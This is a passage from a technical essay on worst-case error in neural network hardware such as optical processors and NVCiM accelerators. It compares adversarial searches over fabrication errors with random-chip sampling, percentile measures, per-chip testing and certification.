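The optical processor has many more weights than that, with 1.44 million adjustable points across four layers, each holding 576 masks of 625 points. But the 32 settings can change these points in only 32 independent ways. If one mask shifts sideways, all its points change together, so a random draw of the settings has far fewer independent changes that could cancel out. The random pixel errors vary independently, but the main search did not adjust them, so it may have missed worse devices.

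The formula gives the ratio of the rises in error above the mean, while the factors of 1.06 to 2.71 are ratios of total error. For example, if the mean error is 2%, the worst random device has 2.5% and the searched device has 4%, the searched device's total error is 1.6 times as large but its rise is four times as large. For the models trained on random settings, Roy and colleagues found rises between 2.0 and 5.4 times as large. Some of these exceed the formula's 2.6, even though the formula assumes equal influence, the most favourable case for the search, so the real response is evidently not linear. A local linear estimate of the searched error was also unreliable, giving between 0.27 and 1.79 times the error the search found.

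### Is the worst chip too unlikely to matter?

The most direct objection to these searches comes from the group that started them. In *Improving Realistic Worst-Case Performance of NVCiM DNN Accelerators*, Yan, Qin and colleagues (2023) put the probability of the worst case below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and write that it "can be safely ignored" in common natural environments. Qin and colleagues also grant that such cases may be extremely rare.

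The number is believable for independent errors. In the linear model, a network with 1,850 equally influential weights has a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of losing even half as much margin as it would in the worst case. Among a trillion chips, the probability that any matches the worst pattern would still be below 10⁻⁸⁸.

The objection rules out the chip with 4% accuracy, but not less extreme chips that are still unacceptable. The worst of the 100,000 random ConvNet chips had an accuracy of 60%, down from 85%. On average, one chip in 100,001 is worse than the worst of 100,000 random chips, whatever the distribution. A run of ten million would therefore contain about a hundred chips at least this bad.

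The objection also depends on independence. Yan and colleagues note that fabrication errors are correlated, both between neighbouring devices and more widely, and then treat all errors as independent to keep the analysis simple. Correlation can make bad chips much more common, although it doesn't have to. Suppose all 121,930 weights have equal influence and share the same error, drawn uniformly within its limits:

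- If half the weights push the margin up and half push it down, the shared error has no effect.
- With a split of 51 to 49, it typically moves the margin seven times as far as independent errors would.
- If all the weights push the same way, one chip in four suffers at least half the worst possible loss.

Roy and colleagues tested this by giving all four layers the same eight settings. In two of the three tasks, the error found by search stayed within 2% of its earlier value, but the worst of 200 random devices became 14% to 48% worse, which brought it much closer to the search result.

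Their worst devices also look plausible. In many of the models trained on random devices, the searched device had the least crosstalk and the lowest extinction ratio in every layer, and almost perfect alignment. These models had learned to work with blurred masks and did badly with sharp ones. Layers built with the same type of modulator would have similar crosstalk and extinction ratios, so one batch of unusually sharp modulators, which a manufacturer would hardly consider defective, could move all four layers towards the worst case.

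I find the objection convincing when the concern is the single worst pattern of a million independent programming errors. I find it weak when the errors have a few common causes, and it doesn't apply when someone chooses the errors on purpose.

### Which requirement needs which number

Yan and colleagues propose replacing the worst case with a percentile. The k-th percentile performance is the accuracy that all but k% of chips exceed. They estimate it by simulating random chips, sorting their accuracies and taking the one at the k-th percentile. With 300 chips and k = 1, this is the third-lowest. The third-lowest of 300 gives only 58% confidence that at most 1% of chips are worse, although they say that the percentile guarantees a lower bound. Taking the lowest of the 300 raises the confidence to 95%.

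Their training method for this measure also adds random noise to the weights, but caps the noise's positive values. It raised first-percentile accuracy by up to 26%. A percentile suits their error model because Gaussian errors have no upper limit, so no worst case exists. But in a run of a million chips, 10,000 may have accuracy below the first percentile, and the percentile doesn't limit how far below it they fall.

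A percentile is enough for a warranty, where the manufacturer can replace the bad chips. Nuclear safety analysis accepts a similar standard, the Wilks limit from 59 random runs. Roy and colleagues show that a model can pass such a test but fail a stricter requirement. In the heat-exchanger task, they set an illustrative limit of 1% on the error in mean pressure. For 11 models, none of the 1,000 random devices exceeded the limit, but the searched device did. Random testing correctly showed that such devices are rare, but it could not show that every device within tolerance meets the limit.

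The requirement therefore decides the test:

| Requirement | What one has to know | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chips are accurate on average | Average perturbed error | Random chips |
| At most 1% of chips fall below a set accuracy | Failure probability | 299 random chips, none of them below |
| Every chip sold reaches the accuracy | Error of each actual chip | A test of every chip |
| Every chip within tolerance would reach it | S, the error of the worst single network | A certificate |
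| No chip within tolerance can get a given input wrong | Whether any allowed perturbation changes that prediction | A certificate for that input |

For the last two, a search can show that the requirement fails but not that it holds. Much of this hardware can't be certified. Roy and colleagues computed an upper bound on the error for two of their models. The bound was nearly exact with the tolerances shrunk to 0.5% of their full size, about twice the error found by search at 1%, and hundreds of millions of times the error found by search at full size.

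A designer who looks only at the average error can also choose the wrong tolerances. When Roy and colleagues widened their tolerances eightfold, from 0.25 to 2 times the original size, the mean error rose by a factor of at most 1.75, while the error found by search rose by a factor of 2.6 to 8.1.

For many products, the practical answer is to test every chip, which Yan and colleagues recommend for safety-critical uses. Once a chip is programmed, its weight errors are set, so it is one particular network, and held-out images can bound its error rate like that of any other network. Extending the bound to a whole production run raises it only a little. For an observed error of 1% on 5,000 test images, the upper limit at 95% confidence rises from 1.4% for a single chip to about 2% if it has to hold for a million chips at once.

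The test covers each chip only as it was on the day of testing. Conductances drift, so a chip that has to work for years needs either repeated tests or a guarantee for a box wide enough to contain the drift.
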